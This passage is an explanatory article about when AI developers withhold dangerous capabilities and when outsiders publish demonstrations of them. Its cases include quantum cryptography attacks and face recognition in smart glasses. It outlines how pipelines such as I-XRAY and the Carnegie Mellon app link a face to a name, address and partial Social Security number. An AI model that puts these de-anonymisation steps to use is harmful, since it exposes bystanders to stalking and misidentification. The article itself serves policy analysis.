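# Withholding dangerous AI capabilities from release, and publishing demonstrations of them

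## What can be withheld, and what a demonstration reveals

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes build a capability, judge that people would abuse it, and decide not to release it. A company can also withhold a capability that it has not built but could readily build from parts it already has. People outside the company may be able to build a working example of the same capability, called a demonstration or proof of concept, and must then decide whether to show it in public.

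Face recognition in camera glasses has been both withheld from release and publicly demonstrated. Meta tried to build it into the first version of its Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the plan over technical difficulties and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). In 2024, two Harvard students combined Meta's glasses with the face search service PimEyes in a project called I-XRAY and identified strangers on the Boston subway. Their video went viral, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). The same two decisions now arise with AI models that find weaknesses in software and encryption, where a mistake could expose far more people.

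### Five things a developer can release or hold back

Releasing an AI capability involves several separate choices. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, warned that treating release as a yes-or-no choice polarises the debate, and asked instead what a developer releases, when, and to whom. As an example of what might be released, suppose a company trains an AI model that takes a photograph of a door key and returns the pattern of cuts needed to copy it. Locksmiths could use it to replace lost keys, and burglars could use it on a key lying on a café table. A capability like this, with both helpful and harmful uses, is called *dual use*.

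The company could sell a finished product, such as a phone app that photographs the key and sends the pattern to a key-cutting machine. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought finished products were dangerous mainly because they make misuse easy enough for people with little technical skill or only a weak wish to do harm. They pointed to Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video. Nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product in the three years it had existed, and they thought this made harmful use vastly less likely.

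The company could also publish the model files, which hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who downloads them can run the key model at home, build an app around it, and remove the company's protections, such as a refusal to copy keys stamped "do not duplicate". Researchers call a model released this way an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) noted that hosting sites can take such a model down, which deters many casual abusers, but that nobody can recall the copies people have already stored. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the developer can also no longer monitor what people do with them.

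The company could instead keep the model's weights on its own servers and offer only access to the running system. Locksmiths would upload photographs and get patterns back, while the company checked who they were, kept records and cut off anyone who misused the system. Access could vary by user. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) gives the example of a company that provides the weights to a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers train the model further, and offers the public a chat window. These controls depend on keeping the weights secure, because a thief who copied them would have the model without any of its protections.

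The method, which includes the code, the collection of key photographs and the training procedure, can also be withheld. A skilled reader could use these to build a rival model without access to the original. Methods are hard to withhold because they come in pieces. Ovadya and Whittlestone described a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that look harmless on their own combine to enable serious misuse.

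Even if a developer withholds the files and the method, a demonstration still reveals that the capability is possible. The sentence "A photograph of a key is enough to copy it" contains neither, yet an engineer who hears it learns that such a project can succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Information Hazards* (2011) that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make it more likely that somebody else will succeed in copying it.

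A developer can release some parts of an AI system and withhold others. Most publishers of open-weight models keep back the training data and code, so the files circulate while much of the method stays private. Customers of an online service can use the model but don't get its files. A scientific paper may explain a method without supplying a system anyone can run. But nobody can sell access to a capability or publish the files while keeping secret that it works. A demonstration also reveals that the capability works, even if its publishers release nothing else.

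### Terms for the risk, and for releasing by degrees

Bostrom calls the danger in that last item an *information hazard*, a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. An example would be a newspaper article accurately reporting that burglars can copy keys from photographs. The hazard can persist after a fact is public, because someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of possibilities to search through, and an article that singles one out shortens the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

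*Marginal risk* is the harm that a release or publication adds beyond what people could already do without it. If hardware shops already sold a cheap gadget that copied any key from a photograph, the company's app would add very little. Few people have measured marginal risk well. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven commonly feared misuses of open-weight models and found that past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of most of them. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still listed systematic comparison with existing tools among the things most evaluations lack. Judging releases by marginal risk can also mislead, because if each new model adds a little to the one before, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also acknowledges this difficulty.

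Developers can limit a release to get some of its benefits without the full risk. In a *staged release*, they put out weaker versions first or start with a small group of users. The key company might begin with a version that reads only bicycle-lock keys and add front-door keys six months later. With *restricted access*, the developer keeps the system's files and lets only approved users work with it. The key company might let only registered locksmiths upload photographs.

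In *coordinated disclosure*, people who find a weakness, whether or not they built anything, tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. A researcher who discovered the photograph trick would go to the lock makers first and give them time to design keys that are harder to read. In computer security, this is a compromise between two older positions, which *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) sets out. One is that publicity gives attackers instructions, and the other is that only publicity lets people protect themselves and pushes vendors to make repairs. The compromise works best when a repair exists and somebody can deliver it, and a new key design doesn't protect the locks already in people's doors.

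### How the two decisions affect each other

A demonstration can undo a company's decision to withhold a capability, because the company controls only its own product, files and method. Although Meta could leave face recognition out of its glasses, it couldn't stop two students from publicly showing that the glasses and a face search service together did much the same job.

Google's quantum computing researchers found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and other systems, using far fewer resources than earlier methods. Some people feared that full publication would help attackers more than defenders. So in March 2026 the company withheld the method and published figures for the resources the attack would need, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without learning the details behind it. One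 version of the attack needs fewer than 1,200 error-corrected quantum bits and 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations. Defenders could use these figures to plan.

The secret lasted about two months before André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published a construction that needed similar resources, used the same key ideas and slightly improved on one of the figures. Gidney, who had found the original improvement, concluded in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the team should publish openly in future, partly because announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it.

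The case is weaker evidence for that second reason than it seems. Four months before the proofs, the same researchers had published a more efficient technique for multiplication, the step of the attack that uses the most resources, in a paper about a different algorithm. Schrottenloher read their earlier papers and combined the ideas in them. We don't know how far the bare fact would have taken someone without those papers. The episode does illustrate Ovadya and Whittlestone's composition problem, since the group had published much of its method before deciding to keep it secret.

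Withholding affects outsiders too, because people cannot prepare for a capability they have never heard of. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found an unreleased face recognition system for smart glasses inside the Meta AI phone app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times. SAN's *Meta adds facial recognition code for its smart glasses without telling anyone* (2026) reported that Meta appeared to have begun adding the code in January, although in April the company still said it was "thinking through" whether to offer such a feature. Meta answered that it was exploring the idea, had shipped nothing to consumers and was not building a central database of faces. The feature was switched off, but a security researcher who reviewed the findings thought few pieces were missing, and Meta removed the code one day after the report, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial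 recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Without WIRED's work, users could not have known how close the feature was.

Sometimes a company tells the public that a danger exists but withholds the details. On December 5, 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and urged a faster move to newer encryption standards that do not have them, but did not disclose their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was among those briefed early. He wrote, "No, we can't give you all the details yet," in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.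 The public learned enough to act, but cannot check how large the danger is.

### The questions in dispute

Whether withholding protects anyone depends on who else can get the capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this simply. Each group finds a substitute for the withheld system at a rate of λ per year, by building one, stealing one or waiting for a competitor's. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt), so a release at that point adds an expected *q* × e^(−λt) to what the group can do, where *q* is how useful the system is to it. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for well-equipped attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, a release would therefore give attackers about 39 per cent of the system's full value and defenders about 50 per cent. Casual abusers, who have almost no other route to the capability, would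 gain nearly the full value.

On those numbers, withholding the key model would hinder the nosy neighbour far more than the professional gang, and it would hinder locksmiths too. But the rates are assumptions. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do, withholding the model would hinder attackers more than defenders. Even if Commey's ordering is right, casual abusers may do enough harm to justify withholding it.

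How long withholding delays a capability's spread depends partly on how quickly others develop it themselves. Ovadya and Whittlestone compared the spread of a technology to a ratchet, because it can't be reversed once a tool is easy to use and has proved useful to abusers. In their account, delay is valuable if defences improve in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are moving their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule, but the weeks or months they gain by not publishing are useful only if others also move faster.

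A company that profits from secrecy, or from looking powerful, is poorly placed to decide what to withhold. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, some researchers supported the decision, while others dismissed it as futile or as a way to create hype, according to Whittlestone and Ovadya's *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019). Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established processes and institutions for such decisions, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Governments also have their own interests. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies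 appear to have carried on, arguing that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

People who build demonstrations have to decide how much to reveal. Publicity may alert abusers, but it may also push companies to build defences, as Ovadya and Whittlestone saw in the case of cloned voices. The decision can depend on the finding, even within one company. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Anthropic described both in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), stating that they did not affect any system in use. The weaknesses announced in December were in cryptography that protects the internet, and the company withheld the method.

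## How glasses can identify a stranger, and what I-XRAY showed

Camera glasses only take the picture, and software on a phone or a distant server works out whose face is in it. The software does this by *face identification*, which means comparing one face with many stored faces to find a match. Unlocking a phone by face is an easier task because the software compares the face only with the owner's.

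### From a picture to a name

Suppose a woman called Ana is reading in a café and a man at the next table is wearing camera glasses. To identify her, software first has to detect her face, which means finding it in the picture and cropping around it. If Ana has her head down, or the man turns too quickly, the software may not find a face to crop.

A neural network then converts the cropped face into a list of numbers, the *faceprint*. Developers train the network on photographs of many people until it gives similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. Faceprints have no common format. In the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a large evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the faceprints from commercial systems ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes. Ana's faceprint is therefore useful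 only to the system that made it, but any system can make its own from her photograph.

Next, the software compares Ana's faceprint with those in a *gallery*, the collection of stored faces it can search. It gives each stored face a similarity score and ranks the faces by score.

The operator also chooses a *match threshold*, the lowest score that counts as a match. A high threshold keeps out most strangers, but it also misses some people who are in the gallery, because their stored pictures are old or blurred. A low threshold finds more of those people but also lets in more strangers. In investigations, such as a search on a crime scene photograph, the threshold is usually zero, and a human examiner reviews a fixed number of candidates. NIST pointed out that this setting returns candidates for everybody, including people who are not in the gallery. If Ana isn't in the gallery, the top candidate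 will be somebody who looks like her.

*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) calls this a central problem of face identification and offers a partial remedy, which is to check where the top-ranked person's other stored pictures rank. If the top result really is Ana, her other pictures should also rank high.

A match gives a person's name when the gallery stores names with faces, or when the matching photograph comes from a web page that names the person. The name then leads to other records, for instance on people-search sites, which list addresses, phone numbers and relatives. Errors accumulate at each step. Suppose the face search finds the right person nine times in ten, the software picks the right name off the page nine times in ten, and the people-search site returns the right person with that name seven times in ten. The man in the café would then get Ana's real address about 57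 per cent of the time, and sometimes he would get an unrelated person's address instead.

### Why the size of the gallery matters

The *false match rate* is the chance that a comparison between two different people scores above the threshold. Multiplying it by the number of images in the gallery gives the expected number of false matches per search. At one false match per million comparisons, a gallery of 100 million images gives about 100 false matches per search. If Ana is in that gallery, her picture appears in the results among about 100 pictures of other people. If the same software searched the 500 contacts on the man's phone, it would give a false match only once in about 2,000 searches.

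The table applies this arithmetic to galleries of other sizes. Its last column gives the false match rate at which only one search in 1,000 would produce a false match.

| Gallery | False matches per search, at one per million comparisons | Rate that gives one false match per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 500 phone contacts | 0.0005 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100,000 faces from one city | 0.1 | 1 in 100 million |
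| 12 million faces | 12 | 1 in 12 billion |
| 100 million faces | 100 | 1 in 100 billion |

Twelve million people is the size of NIST's largest test gallery, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells face recognition systems.

Good software gives far fewer false matches than one in a million comparisons. NIST searched a gallery of 26.1 million mugshots for 331,254 people who were not in it. At a threshold where one search in 400 gave a false match, the rate was about one in 10 billion comparisons. At that rate, a gallery of 100 million images would give a false match about once in 100 searches, and a gallery of 10 billion would give about one per search. These calculations assume that the software compares the new face with every stored face, which some programs don't do. They also assume that all pairs of people are equally likely to produce a false match, which is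 wrong for relatives. NIST found that twins very often score above even a strict threshold.

A strict threshold makes the software miss more true matches, especially in the kind of picture that glasses take. In 2018 tests, NIST set eight leading algorithms to allow a false match in only one search in 100. They missed between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of people in mugshots, but between 31 and 38 per cent of people in news and amateur photographs. The software has improved a great deal since then. IDEMIA Public Security reported that its errors in NIST's border-photograph test fell by more than 40 per cent between its 2025 and 2026 entries. But glasses still photograph people who aren't posing, and *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) describes how sunglasses, blur and low resolution each reduce accuracy.

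Larger galleries also make mistakes more convincing. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 mugshots for the closest lookalike of a "culprit", then put that innocent man in a photo lineup. As the gallery grew, witnesses were more likely to pick him and more confident in the mistake. The researchers name nine people whom US police wrongly arrested after a face search and a mistaken choice from a lineup. Someone who reads a single name off a phone has no lineup to compare it with.

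As a gallery grows, algorithms get worse at recognising that someone is not in it, but their ability to find people who are in it declines much less. The most accurate algorithm NIST tested failed to put the right person first in 0.26 per cent of searches among 640,000 people, and in 0.31 per cent among 12 million.

That is also why a large gallery is a greater threat to privacy. A gallery of five hundred phone contacts can only be used to name people the wearer has already stored, whereas hundreds of millions of pictures from the web include people who have never met the wearer and don't know that they are in any gallery. When a company considers face recognition for its glasses, as Meta did with its unreleased Name Tag feature, its choice of gallery determines much of the risk to privacy.

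### The Carnegie Mellon experiments

More than a decade before I-XRAY, researchers used public photographs to identify strangers. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) describes three experiments first presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2011. Acquisti and Gross worked at Carnegie Mellon University. The team used PittPatt, a commercial face recognition program that Google later bought.

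They began with a dating site whose members used pseudonyms. Without logging in to Facebook, they used a search engine to collect 277,978 Facebook profiles of people who seemed to live in one North American city, and PittPatt found 110,984 faces in the main photographs. They then took 5,818 dating profiles from the same city, of which 4,959 showed a face. Checking every dating face against every Facebook face took over 500 million comparisons and about 15 hours.

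Nobody knew who the daters were, so at least five human judges looked at the software's best match for each profile. A majority of judges accepted 610 of the matches, or about one dating member in ten. Requiring at least two-thirds of the judges to agree reduced the number to 369, or 6.3 per cent. Most judges did not accept PittPatt's best matches for the other 4,300 or so faces. The judges may have mistaken some lookalikes for the same person. On the other hand, the researchers used only one Facebook photograph per person and ignored every match but the top one, and some of the daters were surely not on Facebook.

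The researchers then tried it in person on 93 passers-by at a college building, who agreed to have three webcam pictures taken. While each person filled in a survey, software compared the pictures with faces from the college's Facebook network. For the final analysis, this gallery held 353,234 faces from 27,371 profiles. Three judges looked at the ten best matches for each participant, and for 31 per cent of participants all three agreed that one was right. Participants who saw their matches from a smaller gallery during the survey recognised themselves a third of the time. One man had told the researchers that his privacy settings would keep him from being identified, but they found him in a photograph that a friend had uploaded.

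One third is a generous estimate of how often glasses could identify a stranger, because the participants sat still in good light, almost all of them were on Facebook, and a human chose among ten candidates.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to infer personal details from faces. They took interests, birth dates and home towns from the matching profiles and invited 29 of the participants to check the inferences. Eighteen replied. On average, 3.7 of the five interests listed for each person were correct. The researchers also fed dates and places of birth into an algorithm that predicts Social Security numbers, the nine-digit numbers that US institutions use to check identity. It got the first five digits right within two guesses for three of the 18 people, and within four guesses for five of them. Random guessing would succeed within two tries about 0.003 per cent of the time.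 The sample was small, but the gap is too large for luck to explain.

Acquisti and colleagues also built a phone app that combined these steps. It sent a picture of someone's face to a server, took the best match, looked up the name on people-search sites, and displayed the predicted name and Social Security number over the face on the screen. If several people shared the name, the app chose one in the state where the phone was.

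The team acknowledged that their galleries came from only one city and one college, and that a wider gallery would mean more false matches and slower searches. They expected these limits to ease. They thought search engines might one day index faces as they index words, and that cheap cameras might appear in glasses.

### Face search engines

With face search engines, people no longer have to build their own gallery of faces. A user uploads a photograph to PimEyes, the best known of these engines, and within seconds gets pictures of similar faces with links to the pages they came from. The user then reads those pages to find a name. TRT World's *How a scarily accurate face recognition tool can cause privacy concerns* reported that PimEyes had more than 900 million images and charged $29.99 a month. The company's *Face Search And Reverse Image Search Engine* page now advertises billions of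 images.

PimEyes presents itself as a way to find out where your own pictures appear. A page of lookalikes suits that purpose because people know their own faces and can ignore the wrong ones, but someone searching for a stranger has to guess. The company also advertises "99.5% Search Accuracy", but a single percentage cannot show both how often the service misses the right person and how often it offers the wrong one. A competitor, FaceCheck.ID, is more direct about its purpose and invites visitors to its *Reverse Image Search* to find people online by photo.

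The service is easy to buy even where it is probably illegal. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. In 2026 PimEyes was still selling German customers up to 75 searches a day for €32.90 a month, according to the German article *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces").

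### What I-XRAY did

AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, the Harvard students behind I-XRAY, connected services that anyone could buy. Their software picked out faces in live video from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, and PimEyes found web pages showing the same face. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, read those pages and inferred the person's name and occupation. A people-search site turned the name into a home address, a phone number and the names of relatives. The results went to an app on the wearer's phone. In *I-XRAY*, the document they published with their video, Nguyen and Ardayfio (2024) added that an accurate phone number could also yield the first and last digits of a Social Security number. According to Reason's *Glasses Equipped with Facial Recognition Are in Our Future*, the glasses cost $300 and PimEyes about $30 a month.

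The students tried the system around the Harvard campus and on two strangers at a nearby subway station. One was Kashif Hoda, who was waiting for a train when Nguyen asked him for directions. A few minutes later Nguyen came back and asked whether he was the person who worked on minority issues for Muslims in India. Hoda, who worked in biotechnology, had once been a journalist and had written about marginalised communities there. He learned what had happened a month later, when a friend saw him in the video (The Star, *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn't hard*, 2024, reprinting a New York Times report). Ardayfio greeted the other stranger, a woman, by name and said they had met through a local foundation. She agreed, although they had never met (Henkel and Kremer, *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, 2024).

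The I-XRAY video was a striking demonstration, but it was poor evidence of how well the system works. Although the video makes searches look instant and reliable, the students told The New York Times that a search took a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people they tried. Ardayfio told the technology site The Register that the system was "slow, and not fully accurate". The students didn't publish how many people they tried or what counted as a success. If they tried 30 people and succeeded with ten, the true success rate could plausibly be between 17 and 53 per cent.

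A failed search may find nothing, which leaves the stranger anonymous, or return a lookalike's address, which could send an angry person to the wrong door. Nobody knows how many of I-XRAY's failures were of each kind. The strangers in the video may also have been easy cases, since a former journalist and a woman with links to a charity are more likely than most people to have photographs online next to their names. A proper test would recruit volunteers with and without such photographs, count right names, wrong names and blanks separately, and then check the addresses.

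### What was new about it

Little of I-XRAY was new. The students dated face search engines and the people-search site they used to 2017, and language models that could do the reading to 2022. The Carnegie Mellon phone app had already gone from face to name to records years before.

Nguyen and Ardayfio wrote that language models made the process fully automatic, and that older methods alone could not do this. The phone app weakens that claim, since it also ran without human intervention. But the app depended on a gallery that the researchers had filled in advance with Facebook photographs, each attached to a profile with a name in a predictable place. PimEyes returns links to all kinds of pages, and a news story about a charity dinner might contain thirty names. A language model can often work out which name belongs to the face, so I-XRAY could run automatically on pages from anywhere on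 the open web.

Combining the parts took four days of coding, although Nguyen told Vigliarolo it took two or three. Nguyen said that anyone who could run simple web automations with ChatGPT could build the same thing. He may be right, but Ardayfio had nine years of coding experience and Nguyen had three, so we can infer little from their speed about how a beginner would do. After the students had made their video, PimEyes cut off their access because, its chief executive said, they had uploaded photographs of people without consent.

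The glasses drew most of the attention, but whether they mattered is disputed. Andy Stone, a spokesperson for Meta, said the students' method would work with any camera, phone or recording device, and that the glasses, unlike most such devices, have a light that shows people when the wearer is recording. The students agreed that other cameras would work. Nguyen told Vigliarolo that they had chosen glasses largely to attract attention, and that 99 per cent of the harm a bad actor could do with the tool did not depend on them, since a camera with a strong zoom can photograph a stranger from far away.

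That is right about a stalker across the street, but the glasses make a difference in a conversation, because most people would notice a stranger raising a phone to their face. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how wearers can record with a small gesture or a spoken command, while bystanders lack the cues to interpret the recording or object to it. The light that Stone mentioned was on while Nguyen asked for directions, and Hoda did not notice it.

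## Why Google and Meta held back face recognition in glasses

Google and Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, both had software that could identify people from their faces years before the Harvard students built I-XRAY, and both kept it from the public. Google has kept to that decision for fifteen years, but by 2025 Meta was planning to reverse its own.

### Google's face search and Glass

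In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, told a conference in Britain that the company was unlikely to build a database of faces. He called the technology's accuracy "very concerning" and worried that popularising it might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' news summary *Schmidt: No Facial Recognition for Google*. At another conference on May 31 he said of face recognition, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," as quoted in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* (Simpson, 2011). As far as he knew, it was the only thing Google had built and then decided to stop. He thought people could use it very badly as well as very well.

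Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, later wrote *Your Face Belongs to Us*, a book about face recognition companies. She said in a radio report by Allyn (2023), *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, that Schmidt gave a dictator as an example of the wrong hands for the technology.

Later in 2011 Schmidt told an audience at the University of Minnesota about the system, which took pictures of a room and identified the people in it. According to the Star Tribune, he put the chance of identifying someone at 50 per cent, provided the picture was taken from the front and the person had at least 13 pictures on the internet, which he thought everyone did. He did not mention how often the system gave a wrong name, which matters as much to a stranger as how often it gave the right one.

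In July 2011, weeks after Schmidt's first statements, Google bought PittPatt, the company whose program the Carnegie Mellon researchers had used to identify students. This shows that Google had given up only one use of face recognition. Simpson, of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, took the purchase as a sign that nobody should believe Schmidt. That goes too far, because a company can use face software to sort a customer's own photographs, for example, without letting customers search for strangers.

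In 2013 Google extended the policy to apps by outside developers. It was selling an early version of Glass, a headset with a camera and a small display, and it announced that it would approve no face recognition apps for the device until strong privacy protections were in place. Developers could otherwise have connected Glass to a face search service, much as the Harvard students later did with Meta's glasses. But anyone willing to install software by other means could still ignore the rule.

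### Facebook's prototype and the end of photo tagging

Facebook had already released face recognition for photos. When someone uploaded a picture, its software recognised the faces and helped the person tag their friends. Privacy advocates objected, and in 2015 users in Illinois brought a class action against the company.

While that lawsuit was under way, Facebook's engineers were testing something closer to I-XRAY. *The technology Facebook and Google didn't dare release* (Hill, 2023) describes a demonstration at the company's headquarters in early 2017. The engineer Tommer Leyvand wore a baseball cap with a smartphone strapped to the brim by rubber bands, its camera facing outwards. Two seconds after he turned towards a colleague, a synthetic voice correctly said the man's name. Only a small group of employees knew about the tool. One who saw the demonstration thought at first that it was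 a joke, then found it creepy when the phone began calling out the right names.

The demonstration is limited evidence that the software could identify strangers, because everybody in the room worked for Facebook. The software might have been searching a gallery of a few dozen colleagues or one of a billion users. Most of the uses Hill described involved people the wearer had already met, such as remembering a colleague's name or being reminded at a party that an acquaintance has children. According to Hill's account, quoted in *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2023), Meta had released no version of the product six years later, and Leyvand had left for Apple.

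The question came up again in 2021, the year Facebook released its first camera glasses, which did not have face recognition. At an internal meeting that year, Andrew Bosworth, now Meta's chief technology officer, discussed the idea of a device that could identify someone at a dinner party. He called it "hugely controversial" and said that widespread access to it was "a debate we need to have with the public," according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google may have unreleased biometrics capabilities* (2023).

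In November 2021 Meta also shut down face recognition for photo tagging. It said the technology's helpful uses "need to be weighed against growing concerns" about the technology as a whole, and it promised to delete more than a billion faceprints.

Meta could still rebuild its gallery of faceprints after deleting it. It kept the photographs from which it had made the faceprints. According to a SiliconANGLE (2023) review of Hill's book, it also kept the software, which it switched off but did not delete.

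### Which reasons fit the record

The companies gave some of their reasons in public. Journalists and critics have inferred others from what the companies did.

| Possible reason | Google | Facebook and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| People would abuse it | Stated by Schmidt in 2011 | Stated in general terms in 2021 |
| Privacy lawsuits and settlements | Inferred | Inferred, though the company acknowledged legal concerns in 2021 |
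| Public backlash | Inferred | Implied by Bosworth in 2021 and by a memo in 2025 |
| It did not work well enough | Possibly stated by Schmidt in 2011 | Reported as one reason for leaving it out of the 2021 glasses |
| It might provoke wider regulation | Stated by Schmidt in 2011 | No known statement |
| Another company should go first | Inferred | Inferred from Hill's account |

Poor accuracy does little to explain why the companies held back face recognition after the first few years. Schmidt's remark about accuracy may have meant that the software was worryingly good. Even if he meant that it was poor, face recognition has improved enormously since 2011, and Google still forbids it on its glasses. Facebook's engineers may well have had trouble fitting it into a small pair of glasses in 2021, but by then a phone could do the recognition.

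Fear of abuse fits Google's conduct better than Meta's. Google has kept to its position while the technology improved and competitors appeared, as we would expect if it was worried about the use itself. Schmidt's example, however, was a dictator. Mostly critics of these products name stalking as the danger, with reason, since Allyn reported that stalkers had already used face search tools. Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, wrote in October 2026 that Meta had identified risks to bystanders and vulnerable groups before it launched its glasses in 2021. Meta sold them anyway, without face recognition but with a camera that could film people unnoticed, so knowing about a danger to bystanders was evidently not enough by itself to keep a product off the market.

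The legal reason is much stronger for Meta. Illinois passed a biometric privacy law in 2008 that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints. It also lets individuals sue, and a court can award $1,000 for each negligent violation. To check whether a passer-by is in the gallery, the glasses' software must first make a faceprint of that person, so it processes the faces of people who never consented, including people who aren't in the gallery. A wearer who walked past 1,000 people in Chicago could in theory create $1 million of liability in a day. Settlements are far smaller than the theoretical maximum but still large.

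The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, lists three legal settlements that involved Meta's use of face recognition. In July 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a privacy investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Face recognition was only one of the issues in that case, but the company promised to get users' consent before using it on them. The Illinois class action ended in March 2021 with a $650 million settlement. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle similar claims in Texas.

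The Illinois and Texas settlements, which were specifically about faces, total about $2 billion. According to MacRumors, the maker of Meta's glasses sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, or about $2 billion in sales at around $300 each. One more round of lawsuits could therefore cost as much as a year's sales of the glasses.

The timing also fits, since Facebook shut down photo tagging eight months after the Illinois settlement. The Texas settlement came three years after the shutdown, so it cannot have caused it, although it could have discouraged a return. Neither settlement can explain Google's decision in 2011, because nobody had yet paid a settlement of that kind. The Illinois law already existed, but Schmidt spoke of laws that governments might pass in the future.

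His worry about provoking regulation is the most self-interested of the reasons he gave, since a company that collects information about everyone has a lot to lose from a broad privacy law. Holding back was a poor way to prevent one, because Google had no control over the smaller firms that were scraping faces from the internet indiscriminately. The European Union later banned that practice.

SiliconANGLE's review adds a commercial motive. It reported that Facebook had face recognition projects as early as 2010 but "could afford to bide its time ..." Allyn described a precedent in chatbots, which the largest technology companies had developed for years but released only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The comparison only partly holds, because OpenAI's success threatened Google's main business and no face search company has threatened anyone's. Competitors had been selling face search for years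 when Allyn made the comparison in 2023, and neither Google nor Meta has followed them.

### What Clearview AI did instead

The best known of those competitors is Clearview AI, a search engine for faces built by Hoan Ton-That, an Australian computer engineer, and Richard Schwartz, a former adviser to the New York politician Rudy Giuliani. It collected billions of photographs from the public web, including Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. It sold searches to police departments around the United States while trying to keep its existence secret, as Hill wrote in a book extract published by Marketplace, *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI could change privacy as we know it* (2023). Hill learned about the company partly from a confidential legal memo that a source had obtained.

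Clearview's search works much like PimEyes. Hill told the radio programme Fresh Air that the links it returns could lead to a Facebook, LinkedIn or Venmo account, and from there to a name, friends and possibly a home address. By early 2024 Clearview was advertising a database of more than 40 billion images, according to Reason (2024).

Clearview offered its app to thousands of law enforcement agencies, shared it with private investors and pitched it to businesses, according to the Social Science Research Council. It also monitored users' searches. When a Texas detective who had agreed to help Hill uploaded her photograph, Clearview's technical support phoned within seconds to ask why he had searched for a New York Times reporter, the New Statesman recounted. A company that runs a service on its own servers can use this kind of monitoring to catch abusive users, but here Clearview used it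 to find out who was investigating the company.

Clearview argued that it was only doing for photographs what Google does for links, and the argument has some merit because the pictures were already public. But Clearview's users can look somebody up with only a picture, without the name or other text that an ordinary search engine needs. People who posted holiday photographs under their own names had no way to know that this would one day let a stranger identify them in the street.

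Facebook had refused to release a tool for identifying strangers, but millions of its users had posted their faces with their names, and those photographs allowed Clearview to build one. Deleting its own faceprints in 2021 did not remove the photographs Clearview had already copied. Social media companies sued, but lawsuits could not make the photographs private again.

Google's and Meta's restraint did not stop others from building face search or the police from getting it. It may have done more to keep face search from everyone else. Google could have added it to a product that a billion people already used. Today, someone who wants to identify a stranger has to know that PimEyes exists, pay for it and upload a picture, and most people never do. Ovadya and Whittlestone's point about finished products applies here. The inconvenience does not deter a determined stalker or a government, though.

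The US Department of Homeland Security's 2027 budget includes $7.5 million for smart glasses that could let immigration officers identify people in real time. Ten Democratic senators demanded in May 2026 that the department drop the project, according to Biometric Update's *Google's AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections*.

### Meta changes its mind

Meta responded to the I-XRAY story in October 2024 by stressing that the same thing could be done with any camera. Within a year, 404 Media, which had reported that story, drew on reporting by The Information to report in *Well, Well, Well* that Meta itself intended to put face recognition in the glasses.

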